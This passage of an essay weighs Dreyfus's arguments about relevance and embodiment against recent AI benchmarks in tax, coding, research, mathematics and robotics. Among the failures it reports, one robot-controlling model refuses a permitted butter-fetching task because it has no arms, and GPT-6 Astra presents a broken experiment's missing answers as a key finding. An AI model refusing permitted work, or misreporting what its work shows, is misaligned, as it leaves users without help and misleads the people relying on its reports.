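| TinyLlama v0.2 | 10.0 | 10 each time |
| TinyLlama v1.0 | 10.0 | 10 each time |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4 | 0–11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.6 | 0–13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.8 | 0–5 |
| Phi-1 | 0.0 | 0 each time |

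The top four models were commercial, and the rest were small ones that anyone can download. All are now far out of date, so the design of the test is more interesting than the scores.

The test resembles the micro-worlds of the 1960s, because Oka chose the ten facts and the models only had to sort them. A real guide might remember that the library closes early on Mondays, or notice that the visitor is on crutches, without being given a list. But the models did more than a program for stacking blocks could. They weren't told that ambulances can hold up traffic or that people should keep away from a collapsing building, and a symbolic program would have needed a rule for each. ChatGPT 4o handled only one fact inconsistently, the flashing windows, and a person would find that fact's importance the hardest to judge.

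The situation doesn't really change partway through either. The "later" news about the closed path is in the same prompt, so a model has read it before it starts writing about the first route.

A more serious problem with the grading is that the prompt contains no map, so nobody could check whether a proposed route would get the visitor to the library. ChatGPT 4o could mark only how reasonable an answer sounded, and it marked its own answers as well as the other models'. Oka hid the models' names from it and acknowledges that people would need to check its marks. One reason to doubt the marks is that the scores for the two versions of Phi-3 differ by nine points. Oka suggests this may come from small differences in wording, because the content of the answers was superficially the same.

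The test shows that some models from early 2025 could sort a short list sensibly and write a convincing explanation, but Dreyfus's argument was about situations where there is no list.

### Clear instructions and messy files

Two tests of accounting work from October 2026 show how much difference the list makes. In the first, everyone knew what the task was. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI models, hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified tasks from its accounting benchmark without AI. They averaged about 37%, and most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the average accountant.

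These tasks were well defined, so the result shows that models calculate accurately and follow instructions, but it is little evidence about whether they can judge relevance. The other test, Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), deals with tax and comes much closer to a fair test of that ability. An agent gets a client's request and a folder of records, typically about 30 files and in one case 123, and isn't told which records matter. One client, a firm that services industrial silos, assumes it operates only in Alabama, but a log of its crews' jobs shows them working in five states, so it may owe tax in all five.

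Another client, Anna, wants to know whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. She moved out in August 2024. Under the usual American rules, a seller who lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale can exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax. Anna would qualify on either date. But if the sale were delayed until October 2027, the five years would begin in October 2022, and she would have lived there for less than two of them. A good adviser would mention this, because sales sometimes fall through.

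OpenAI's Astra did not mention the deadline in any of five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus mentioned it in all five. Astra had the relevant fact, since it correctly applied the two-year rule to both of the dates Anna asked about, but it failed to recognize that the fact mattered to her beyond the question she had asked. Dreyfus said that machines would fail in this way. But neither model has a body or needs somewhere to live, so lacking these things can't explain why Opus caught the deadline and Astra missed it.

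That is only one case, and an agent that mentioned every rule it came across would also have caught the deadline. Opus did worse with a separating couple who asked how to divide their retirement accounts. It told them they were not legally married and advised them to keep the accounts separate. Surge AI presents this plan as based on an assumption Opus hadn't verified.

Across all 50 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 9.6% and Opus 5.5 at 9.2%. These figures sound worse than they are, because an attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the task's criteria, so an agent can do most of the work properly and still fail nearly every task. On a task with 40 criteria, for example, an agent can miss at most two. An agent that had an independent 87.5% chance of meeting each criterion would pass only about 11% of the time.

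Surge AI doesn't give a score for human tax advisers, and many of them might also fail this standard, given how Mercor's junior accountants did on easier work. Surge AI also sells expert data for training models, so it benefits from showing that models still need it. The example of Anna is still persuasive because a reader can check it with a calendar.

### What a programmer leaves unsaid

Software can be used to study judgments of relevance, even though programs follow explicit rules. A programmer who changes a program has to meet many expectations that nobody writes into the request, such as reusing the project's existing code, following its conventions, and writing tests that would catch a real mistake.

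Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around such expectations. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The benchmark tests whether a project's maintainer would accept the agent's change. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds criteria for thoroughness, which cover things an agent should infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program but hasn't noticed the same bug in a parallel part, a thorough agent fixes both.

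Cognition contrasts this with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose instructions spell out almost everything. The agent must build a faster version of a program for comparing networks, and the instructions specify which features it can leave out, how to treat an oddity of Python, and that the result must run at least 5,000 times faster. Such a task can be very hard, but whoever wrote it has already decided what matters.

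On FrontierCode 2.0, a solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and other solutions earn points for each criterion they meet. Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The models' scores are much further apart than on the previous version, where Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and Kimi K3 scored 44.2%. Kimi K3 scored only 17.7% on the new version.

This might mean that weaker models depend more on someone telling them what to consider. But the tasks also became bigger, with the reference solutions changing 67% more files on average, so the drop could have other causes.

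Cognition's own checks suggest that people also miss a good deal. Reviewers often found subtle flaws in the solutions that the projects had adopted, and in 80% of the tasks the reference solution now differs from the one the project used. Agents miss things that any good maintainer would expect, but in one case an AI agent doing the checking found a security hole that a project's maintainers had overlooked. People confirmed it and reported it to the maintainers.

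### Mistaking a fault for a finding

Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work and graded them as it would grade an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that require judgment. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble designing feasible experiments.

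In one test, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on what other models could do. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. An experienced researcher would have suspected the setup and stopped the analysis to fix the limit. Astra instead reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

This failed experiment works as a test of changing contexts, though nobody designed it as one. Astra had been interpreting results and should have switched to finding out what was wrong with the experiment. It had the evidence that this was necessary. A symbolic program that selected the wrong frame would have made a similar mistake by continuing an analysis that no longer suited the situation. But people do this too, and science has a long history of apparent discoveries that were later traced to faulty equipment. One failed experiment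 can't show how often agents miss such a change, or whether they miss it more often than junior researchers do.

Fable 5.1 made the opposite mistake when Epoch gave it many examples of Epoch's style and asked for a graphic. The model produced a chart so full of information that it was hard to read, while Epoch's designer had drawn a simple one. An agent can misjudge relevance by including too much as well as by leaving something out, and tests that only award points for what an answer contains won't detect the excess.

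Epoch later repeated the exercise with six models, including newer ones. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Epoch's tests meet the conditions for a fair test better than most. The models had to gather the context themselves, and Epoch judged what they produced. But the tests cover only one organization's work, and Epoch's idea of a good chart depends partly on its house style. A new employee would also have some trouble with that style for at least the first few weeks.

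### Unfamiliar games and long jobs

Agents do well in some settings where nobody has told them what matters. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts an agent in small, unfamiliar game-like environments, and the agent has to find out how each one works by trying things. OpenAI reports in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, says in the announcement that Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

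An agent can't get through such a game efficiently by trying everything, so Astra must have been reasonably good at guessing which features of a new environment were worth investigating. This is a better result than Pengi's. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 decided what could matter in each game, as Agre did for Pengi, but they didn't tell Astra.

The ARC-AGI-3 games are still small worlds in which everything serves a purpose. A kitchen or an office contains far more that is irrelevant to the task. A player also knows throughout that she is playing a game, and no outside event, such as a smoke alarm, interrupts it.

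Learning over a longer period seems harder for models. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test of whether models get better at a complex board game by playing it, and the results suggested that they struggle to. This is consistent with the difference between the notes a model keeps and the habits a person forms.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to lose track of what it is doing. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks done by operating a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. An agent that had to search everything it knew after each click, as Fodor's Hamlet would, could not complete these tasks this quickly. But the scores don't show why the agents failed the remaining tasks. An agent may have forgotten what the task was for, or it may have clicked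 the wrong button.

The Remote Labor Index consists of projects that clients paid freelancers to do, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. Part of the improvement came from better software around the newer models.

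This standard is demanding, and agents get no credit for explanations. But it also measures much besides the ability to judge relevance. An agent may understand exactly what a client wants from an animation and be unable to produce it. So although the low scores show that agents can't yet replace most freelancers on such projects, the cause may not be poor judgment of relevance.

### Finding the theorem that helps

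Mathematics is a good test of Fodor's version of the problem, in which a fact from anywhere might be relevant. A computer can check a proof line by line by following rules, but mathematicians trying to find a proof have no rule for choosing which of the thousands of known results to use. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, a statement about whole numbers, by proving something about curves that for centuries nobody had connected with it.

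AI systems can now find solutions as well as check them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Capable people have already tried the obvious methods on a problem that has been open for decades, so whatever finally works is likely to be something they hadn't thought relevant or hadn't known how to use.

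A computer can't do this just by being fast. Suppose a proof depends on combining five results out of 10,000 that might help. There are about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> ways to choose five, and a machine testing a million of them every second would need some 26,000 years to test them all. It would also have to work out how to combine the five. A system that succeeds in days or weeks must be trying promising combinations far more often than it would by chance. Nobody wrote rules for which combinations are promising, and mathematicians couldn't have supplied them.

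There is now a partial answer to the question of how relevance is judged, on which Fodor found only silence. A network can learn from examples what tends to help with what, much as mathematicians do. This doesn't fully explain how either networks or mathematicians do it.

Mathematics is a favourable case for machines because a wrong guess does little harm. Checking exposes the error, and the system can use that result to make a better guess. The problem also determines what counts as success, whereas a correct answer to the tax question Anna asked may still be poor advice.

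FrontierCS 2, a computer science test from the University of California, Berkeley, has the same advantages. Faisal (2026) describes it in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*. Its makers took the code from 48 published papers and deleted the part containing each paper's main contribution. An agent then had five hours, with no internet access, to write a replacement that performed better than the original. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 28 cases and GPT-6 Astra in 22.

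A model that matches a published method might just be repeating a paper it read in training, but that is a weaker explanation when the model improves on the method. Still, the gap in the code showed the agent where it could improve the system and roughly what was needed. The original authors had to notice, among everything they might have worked on, that this part of the system was worth improving. GPT-6 Astra got that sort of judgment wrong at Epoch, when it mistook missing answers for a key finding.

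### How much of the competence claim survives

The strong form of the competence claim, that a machine without a human-like background cannot tell what matters unless someone has listed it, is false for work done through text and software. Agents navigate unfamiliar games, use results from distant areas to solve open problems in mathematics, and sometimes tell a client about a deadline she hadn't asked about.

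A more modest version is that such machines can't do open-ended work as dependably as a good professional. The evidence so far fits this. No model has met the standard Epoch sets for its own staff, and the best agents fail about nine out of ten of Surge AI's tax tasks. But what machines haven't done yet is weak evidence of what they can't do when they keep succeeding at tasks they used to fail. For example, Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

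Dreyfus distrusted this sort of reasoning. He remarked that the first man to climb a tree could have claimed to be making progress towards the moon. The remark fit the programs of the 1960s, which did well in micro-worlds and then stalled. Language models have not stalled in that way. In eighteen months, they went from failing at simplified accounting tasks to outscoring every accountant in Mercor's study, and the same general-purpose models also write code and prove theorems. They could still stall short of good professional judgment, but these results don't show where.

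The remaining failures share a pattern that Dreyfus would have recognized. Agents do best when someone else has decided what counts as success, and they are less reliable when they have to judge what a client needs to know, whether a result means anything, or what to leave out of a chart. A person who cares how things turn out has a reason to ask such questions, so one might conclude that the agents lack this concern.

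A more ordinary explanation is that models have had less useful training in that kind of judgment. Developers can easily reward a model for code that passes its tests, but they can't automatically check whether a report stresses the right finding. If so, agents should improve as experts mark more of their reports and tax advice, even though the agents' needs, or lack of them, stay the same. Surge AI and Mercor, which supply AI developers with such experts, are in effect betting on this explanation.

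## Robots and skilled handling of physical things

A robot that picks up a wet mug has to squeeze it with the right force, a skill that an agent preparing a tax return never needs. Dreyfus thought that the rest of human intelligence depends on such skills, so robots test the competence claim where he was most confident of it. Wheeler notes that many researchers also regard building a robot as the "ultimate litmus test" for any proposed solution to the frame problem.

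### Brooks's robots, Pengi and Cog

In March 1986, after years of hostility, MIT's AI laboratory let its graduate students invite Dreyfus to explain why AI researchers should study Heidegger. That year, Rodney Brooks criticized the robots of the time in print. A typical robot scanned the room, built an internal map, planned a route and then set off. If someone moved a chair in the meantime, the map was wrong. Brooks's robots worked on the principle that "the best model of the world is the world itself", so they kept no map and checked their sensors continually.

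Brooks divided the control program into layers, each of which connected sensors to motors. The lowest layer turned the robot away from anything too close, the next made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places. A higher layer could override a lower one, but the lower one kept running. A robot on its way to a far door would therefore still swerve round a chair that someone had just moved, even though no layer contained a description of the chair.

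Brooks said this was how his robot could handle the frame problem, and he was right about the updating part. But such a robot would treat a chair and a sleeping dog alike, as obstacles.

Agre and Chapman's game-playing program Pengi did use representations, which Agre called deictic. Each stood for a role, such as "the block I am about to kick", that different blocks could fill at different moments. In a kitchen, "the cup I am filling" would refer to whichever cup was under the kettle. This would be efficient for making tea, but it would not help a robot tell the brother's mug from an identical one.

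In both designs, as Dreyfus objected, people had decided in advance what could matter. Brooks then moved from insect-like robots to a humanoid one. He and Daniel Dennett set out to build Cog, which would speak, coordinate its hands and eyes, and protect itself from harm. By 2007 Cog was in a museum, and according to Dreyfus the project had achieved none of its goals. Dennett told him that progress was slower than expected and that the project had been short of graduate students. Dreyfus replied that the students wouldn't have left if there had been real progress. This is a poor argument, since students also leave because they graduate or the money runs out. His better argument was that Brooks and Dennett had assumed that human intelligence is insect intelligence with more added. Brooks himself later suggested that "perhaps at this point we simply do not get it".

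People had to think of each new behaviour for the robot Cog, just as they had to think of each new fact for the Cyc database. Later, more capable robots learn most of their behaviour.

### A planner and a trained hand

Engineers now control general-purpose robots in two main ways, and often combine them. In the first, a language model directs the robot in a loop like the kitchen robot's. The model works out the next step in words and calls a skill, such as driving to a place or picking something up, and a separate program moves the motors. Google DeepMind's planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, works like this. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how it plans tasks lasting several minutes, hands the movements to a second model and tracks progress.

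That second model is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement. The start-up Physical Intelligence built one called π0.7 from two parts, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. An open language model with four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes in the instruction, and a smaller network with 860 million generates the motions. For a common type of single arm, a VLA outputs eight numbers at each moment, seven for the joint positions and one for the gripper. The arm moves, the cameras take new pictures and the network runs again.

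To train a VLA, people steer a robot through a task by remote control, often hundreds of times. Training then adjusts the network until its output in a given scene is close to what the person made the arm do. Nobody states how to hold a mug, and the robot instead learns the skill from records of these movements. Deep Blue similarly got some of its chess from records of grandmasters' games.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is the closest thing in current robotics to absorbed coping. It moves in response to how the scene looks, without writing out steps or needing a list of an object's properties. But a VLA that has only imitated people lacks the sense of getting closer to or further from the best position, which Dreyfus took from Merleau-Ponty's idea of maximal grip. If the arm drifts into a position no demonstrator was in, nothing in the training data shows which way to correct it. Physical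 Intelligence has since also used reinforcement learning to train a model, π*0.6, on its own experience, which makes the difference from human coping smaller.

Dreyfus thought philosophers had mistaken a detached planner for the ordinary person, and the language model controlling a robot resembles that planner. It looks at a photograph, names what is there and reasons about it. In his account, people do this when their coping is blocked, but the model does it at every step. This process is slow. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled several robots. On a humanoid, the model spent about 90% of each run deliberating. One attempt at handling an object took over an hour.

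Dreyfus would have expected the planner to interfere with trained skill. He wrote that observing ourselves hammering interferes with our performance, although it may help a learner in the long run. The same team ran something close to a test of this on RoboDojo, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. A VLA alone succeeded 6.9% of the time. When GPT-6 Astra set the subgoals and left the movements to the VLA, the rate was 5.8%. When Astra checked each movement the VLA proposed and could change or reject it, the rate rose to 23.6%, and checking four movements at a time gave 25.8%. Astra without the VLA succeeded 15.6% of the time.

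So the constant supervision helped a great deal. This doesn't refute Dreyfus, because he was talking about experts, and a VLA that fails 93% of the time is a beginner. A better test would be to have Astra check a VLA that already succeeds nearly every time. If the checking made the VLA perform worse, Dreyfus's observation about hammering would hold for robots too.

### When the robot needs no dexterity

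A robot asked to bring butter can fail because it drops the butter or because it doesn't notice that the person who asked has left the room. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) separated these two kinds of failure by removing dexterity from the test. It used a small wheeled robot with a tray and no arms. A language model could drive and turn the robot, take photographs, read a map and exchange messages with people. The tasks were stages in delivering butter, such as finding the packages by the door and working out from a "keep refrigerated" label which bag held the butter. Each model had five attempts at each task.

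The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks. Three people who steered the same robot using a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance, averaged 95%.

One task was to take the butter to someone who had moved from the place marked on the map. The robot had to recognize that nobody was there and ask where the person was. All six models failed on every attempt, and all three people succeeded. In another task, the robot had to wait until the person confirmed taking the butter. The models waited in 10% of attempts, and two of the three people did. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and left for its charger six seconds later.

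These were failures to notice what mattered, since driving up to a desk and waiting takes no manual skill. The people also had no bodily advantage in the room, because they saw through the robot's camera and moved on its wheels. Dreyfus could fairly have cited this result, because they did have a lifetime's familiarity with deliveries and with people who wander off, which is what he meant by background.

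The robot also drove down some stairs. It avoided them once the researchers told the model it had wheels, but the researchers pointed out that nobody could list every such constraint for a more complicated machine. They were in the position of the symbolic programmer who writes a rule about spoons in cups and then needs another about recipe cards. One model made the opposite mistake and refused to fetch butter because it had no arms, although its instructions explained what sort of robot it was.

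However, all of these models are more than a year old, and five attempts per task is a small sample. A model that fails to look for an absent person may also need only a little training on such cases. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Google's newer planning model stops a humanoid when somebody comes near and restarts it once the area is clear. This is useful, but the developers had already identified nearby people as relevant.

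### Plugs, flowers and an open refrigerator

The study of GPT-6 Astra is newer, and its results are more mixed. The model was tested on eight real robots with no demonstrations to learn from, only notes people had written about the robot and sometimes the task. It could not call ready-made skills such as "pick" or "insert". A person judged each result by what had physically happened.

Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts. It tried to insert a plug 11 times, on three robots, and failed every time. What to do with a plug is obvious, so these were failures of dexterity. Astra succeeded in 9 of 23 attempts at tasks that required driving around and searching for something.

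Astra's most interesting success was putting a flower into a vase. The gripper held the stem from above, so the mouth of the vase was hidden from the camera on the robot's wrist. Astra failed with a one-armed robot. With a two-armed robot, it pointed the free arm's camera at the vase and then put the flower in. Like Astra, Dreyfus's gallery visitor uses her body to get a better view, but she responds to a felt tension, whereas Astra had to work out that it needed another view. Astra is unlikely to have copied this camera movement from recordings of people operating robots, because the operators usually watch with their own eyes and have no reason to move a camera.

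The researchers then put Astra in a simulated apartment where time passed while it deliberated. They gave it requests such as making breakfast without stating the obvious obligations. After storing the milk, the robot started carrying fruit and left the refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes. While moving a book, it knocked things off the desk and pushed the monitor out of place with its elbow. It handled the milk and the book, the objects it was attending to, without clumsiness. The open refrigerator is a small example of Wheeler's harder problem, because something outside the current step had become important and the agent continued with that step.

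Other failures in the apartment had different causes. Astra kept pushing a tap that it should have turned, and the sink overflowed. It also watched an egg and correctly decided to switch off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner stayed on for about another 90 seconds and the egg charred. The model identified what was relevant but acted on it too slowly. Most simulators don't reveal this weakness because they pause simulated time while a model computes. On RoboDojo, tasks with 8 to 76 seconds of movement took an average of 55 minutes of computation.

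Astra also misjudged what it had done when asked to hang mugs on pegs in RoboDojo. It saw a handle overlap a peg in the camera image and concluded that the mug was hanging, but the mug ended up on the table. A person would probably feel whether the peg was taking the weight. The mistake doesn't settle whether Astra's goal was about the mug or only about such an image, because people misjudge pictures too.

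The researchers chose these episodes to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often Astra leaves a refrigerator open, and people also leave refrigerators open. But the episodes do show that better dexterity alone would not have saved the egg, and that noticing and dexterity can fail separately in one model.

### New places and new chores

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent test so far, with 5,699 comparisons run between September and October 2026 at 124 sites in offices, libraries, homes, food courts and factories. At each site, an evaluator made up a task from whatever objects were there. Two systems then attempted it on the same robot, one after the other, and the evaluator didn't know which was which. The test covered five VLAs and three general-purpose language models, none of them trained on the particular task.

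The systems failed at most of the tasks. The researchers sorted the tasks into six categories, such as stacking, opening things and using tools, and no system completed more than 13% of the tasks in any category. The completion rate was 30.7% on tasks that evaluators rated easy and 0.4% on the hardest.

Overall, the general-purpose models did at least as well as the specialists. In 901 head-to-head trials against a VLA, the language model got further in 394, the VLA got further in 265, and the rest were ties. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were clearly ahead of their VLA opponents, and Grok 4.7 was behind. In an unfamiliar place, a planner that was not trained to handle objects can therefore compete with a model that was, at least while both perform poorly.

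Training the VLAs on the tasks changed the results greatly. In a second test, with five tasks for each robot, each VLA learned from 100 demonstrations per task, recorded on the same robot and in the same place as the test, and then made 25 attempts.

| Robot | Best VLA | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a cheap single arm | GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% |
| Franka, a research-grade single arm | π0.5 | 84.0% |
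| YAM, a pair of arms | π0.5 | 93.6% |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | none | 0% |

With this training, π0.5 put a mug on a coaster in all 25 attempts. Another VLA, G0.5, was trained on the same demonstrations but never succeeded. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs before this training and first after it.

Many of the remaining failures were clearly due to poor dexterity. One VLA got a laptop lid nearly shut in 24 of 25 attempts but fully closed it in only seven. These tests provide little evidence about whether a robot can notice what matters. A robot that has seen 100 demonstrations of closing this laptop at this desk has almost no relevance problem left to solve, because people solved it when they chose the task. Dreyfus could make the same objection to the 93.6% figure that he made to the micro-worlds.

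Figure, a Californian robot maker, tested the case in between, where the chore is familiar and the home is new. It rented 30 homes and had its humanoids tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed 56% of the trials. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a robot got no credit for a partly finished chore, so tidying a room meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. The robots had practised the three chores elsewhere, but not in these homes or with these toys, towels and bedding.

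These are the company's own results, and 56% is well below what people would accept from a cleaner. Still, the robot used what a bed in an unfamiliar house had in common with its practice beds, despite differences that nobody had listed. Brooks's robots and Pengi couldn't do this. The results don't show whether a robot would stop making the bed if it found a cat asleep under the duvet.

### Whether the body has to be like ours

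Dreyfus and his brother held that a network would need a humanlike body to learn humanlike associations. The success of robots with other kinds of body counts against this. In RoboColosseum, a pair of arms with pincers and three cameras, but no legs, face or skin, did far better than the humanoid. Google DeepMind's results also count against it. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports a 74.2% success rate for picking up and placing objects with simple grippers, while a humanoid with five-fingered hands tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and screwed in a light bulb in 36%.

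That doesn't make pincers better than hands. Tying a bag is harder than moving a block, and the humanoid in RoboColosseum had to fold towels and load a washing machine. Hands are harder to control because they can do more. But machines with humanlike bodies have shown no visible advantage so far, and they should have one by now if such a body is what lets a machine recognize the similarities that people see.

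Skills can also transfer between robots with different bodies. According to ForkLog's *Former Google engineers unveil AI for robots with untrained skills*, π0.7 folded T-shirts on a type of robot for which it had no laundry data. Parada says Google DeepMind typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt its smaller VLA to a new two-armed robot, even one with a very different shape and sensors. On Dreyfus's account, a skill is a particular body's way of responding to a situation, so he would have had trouble explaining why so much of a skill carries over to a different body.

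Dreyfus could reply that people chose the tasks, gave the demonstrations and built the kitchens, so the robots use similarities that human bodies established. This is probably true, but it implies that a robot can learn these similarities secondhand, as a language model does from text.

### Whether some physical training is needed

A weaker claim is that a machine must learn from physical action of some kind, whatever its body is like. The amount of such data that robot makers collect supports this claim. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a VLA that learned from more than 100,000 hours of real movement. It completed 57.4% of the tasks in RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks.

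Figure's experiment supports the claim more directly. The company trained two models with the same design on the same practice data, but first trained one of them on a large collection of recordings of people going about their activities. That model succeeded in 56% of trials, while the other, which started from random numbers, succeeded in 9%. The recordings helped a great deal, but the experiment doesn't show that only records of physical action could have done so. Figure could have tested this by starting the weaker model from one already trained on text and images, the starting point it used for an earlier system.

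The recordings were of people, though, and the robot still benefited. So if bodily engagement is necessary, it can be partly someone else's.

GPT-6 Astra's 17 successes in 18 attempts are evidence against even the weaker claim, because it had no training specific to those robots. But it relied on engineers' software to convert a position for the gripper into joint angles. In the RoboDojo tests, its success rate fell from 15.6% to 9.7% when it had to give the joint angles itself. With a pair of five-fingered hands, it failed all three attempts to grasp a toy, then succeeded in all three after a person wrote the grasping routines. That person had put a small piece of manual skill into explicit instructions, which is some evidence against the formalization claim, though one grasp is only a small part of the background.

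The weaker claim therefore looks false for picking up a solid object but may well be true for handling that depends on contact. Astra never inserted a plug, and it folded cloth on one robot in two of four attempts. After 100 demonstrations, two of the VLAs in RoboColosseum put a towel in a basket in at least 24 of 25 attempts. The tasks were different, so this comparison is only suggestive. A fair test would give a VLA and a model like Astra the same plug and sensors, with demonstrations for the VLA and written advice for the other model.

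Sensors could matter as much as training. While Astra was repeatedly trying to grasp with one of the five-fingered hands, a finger joint stalled under the load. The model had no direct way to detect the strain. Its only protection was a temperature limit it had set for itself, and it had to stop when the hand reached 62 °C. Dreyfus and his brother wanted a machine with a body that could be injured, and this machine had one. A person would have felt the strain and let go much sooner, which suggests that information about the state of one's own body is part of skill. An engineer can supply that information with a force sensor, without giving the robot a reason to care about its hand.

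## What it takes to have a goal about a physical object

A robot with no reason to care about its hand may have no reason to care about the mug it is holding either. Defenders of the goal claim think this matters even if the robot never drops anything. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent has a goal about a mug only if the mug figures as a mug for that agent.
2. A mug figures as a mug only for an agent with a background of coping and concern, meaning practised ways of dealing with things and a stake in how they turn out.
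3. Language-model agents have no such background.
4. So their goals are not about mugs.

Only the premise about coping and concern comes from Dreyfus. He tied significance to needs, and he wrote that being drawn to act reveals a world in which people can sometimes "step back and perceive things as things". The premise that language-model agents lack this background applies what he said about earlier machines to a kind he never discussed.

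The phrase "figures as a mug" could mean that the agent encounters the mug as something to drink from, as the woman does when she makes tea. The premise about coping is plausible on this reading, but an agent can have a goal about an object without encountering it as something to use. Museums hold Roman dodecahedra, hollow bronze objects with twelve faces, and nobody knows what they were for. A curator who wants one moved to another case has a goal about it, even though she doesn't know how to use it.

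The phrase could also mean something weaker, that the agent treats the mug as a thing that exists apart from any picture or description of it. A goal about the mug plausibly requires this, since otherwise the goal could equally be about the picture. But on this reading, it is no longer obvious why the agent would need coping or concern. John Haugeland and Brian Cantwell Smith offer the best arguments that it would.

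### Haugeland on caring

Haugeland, a philosopher inspired by Dreyfus, gave symbolic AI its nickname, "good old-fashioned AI". In his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language", he asked what a system needs in order to understand ordinary text. *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) applies his answer to language models.

Some of Haugeland's requirements concern common sense. A reader told that someone left a raincoat in the bathtub "because it was still wet" has to know that "it" refers to the raincoat, not the bathtub. Lemelin reports that ChatGPT gets this right and can explain why the other reading makes no sense. Another requirement is following a story. Haugeland's example, which Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* reproduces, is about a man called Khoja. He sees the moon in a well and tries to pull it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock and comes loose, and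 Khoja falls on his back. He sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. Lemelin thinks language models now appear to meet all requirements of this sort.

Haugeland's last requirement for understanding a story was that readers must care about who they themselves are. Stories are full of guilt, folly and self-respect, and he thought only someone to whom such things could matter personally could understand those stories. He summed up his objection as "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". In 1979 he wrote only that machines "at present" lacked the personality this would take. By 2006 he was "quite confident" that computational machines could not take responsibility for what they value and do.

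This argument is about reading, and it applies much better to Khoja's pride than to an instruction to put a mug on a shelf. Haugeland came closer to the question about goals in an interview, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (Haugeland and Pagondiotis, 2006). He distinguished between original and derivative intentionality. Intentionality is the property of being about something, and a shopping list's is derivative because the list is about milk only because a person wrote it with milk in mind. Haugeland argued that something has original intentionality only if it can get the things it is about right or wrong, and those things themselves determine which.

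His example was science. A theory allows only some experimental results, so an experiment can conflict with it. Someone who didn't care about such conflicts couldn't be a scientist, because nothing would drive her to resolve them. Resolving them may occasionally even require a scientist to give up the whole theory, and with it her understanding of herself as a professional.

A kitchen agent faces a small conflict of this kind when its notes list the mug as on the shelf but the camera shows it on the table. If the conflict didn't affect anything the agent did, it would be hard to maintain that, for the agent, the notes were about the mug. So Haugeland was right that an agent has to be able to get a thing wrong in a way that affects what it does. But the conflict needn't affect the agent personally. An agent that looks again and corrects its notes is doing what caring leads the scientist to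 do. Haugeland would object that a machine only follows its rules, whereas a person can decide whether to follow hers. That may be an important difference, but a person can have a goal about a mug without refusing any instructions.

The requirement that an agent care about who it is also excludes too many animals and people. A dog digging for a bone has a goal about the bone, and a toddler reaching for a mug has a goal about the mug, though neither worries about who they are. Haugeland tied the deepest kind of responsibility to a form of intentionality that he thought only humans had, so dogs could still have another form. His argument gives some reason to doubt that an agent understands what the mug means to the woman, but little reason to doubt that it can aim to put the mug on a shelf.

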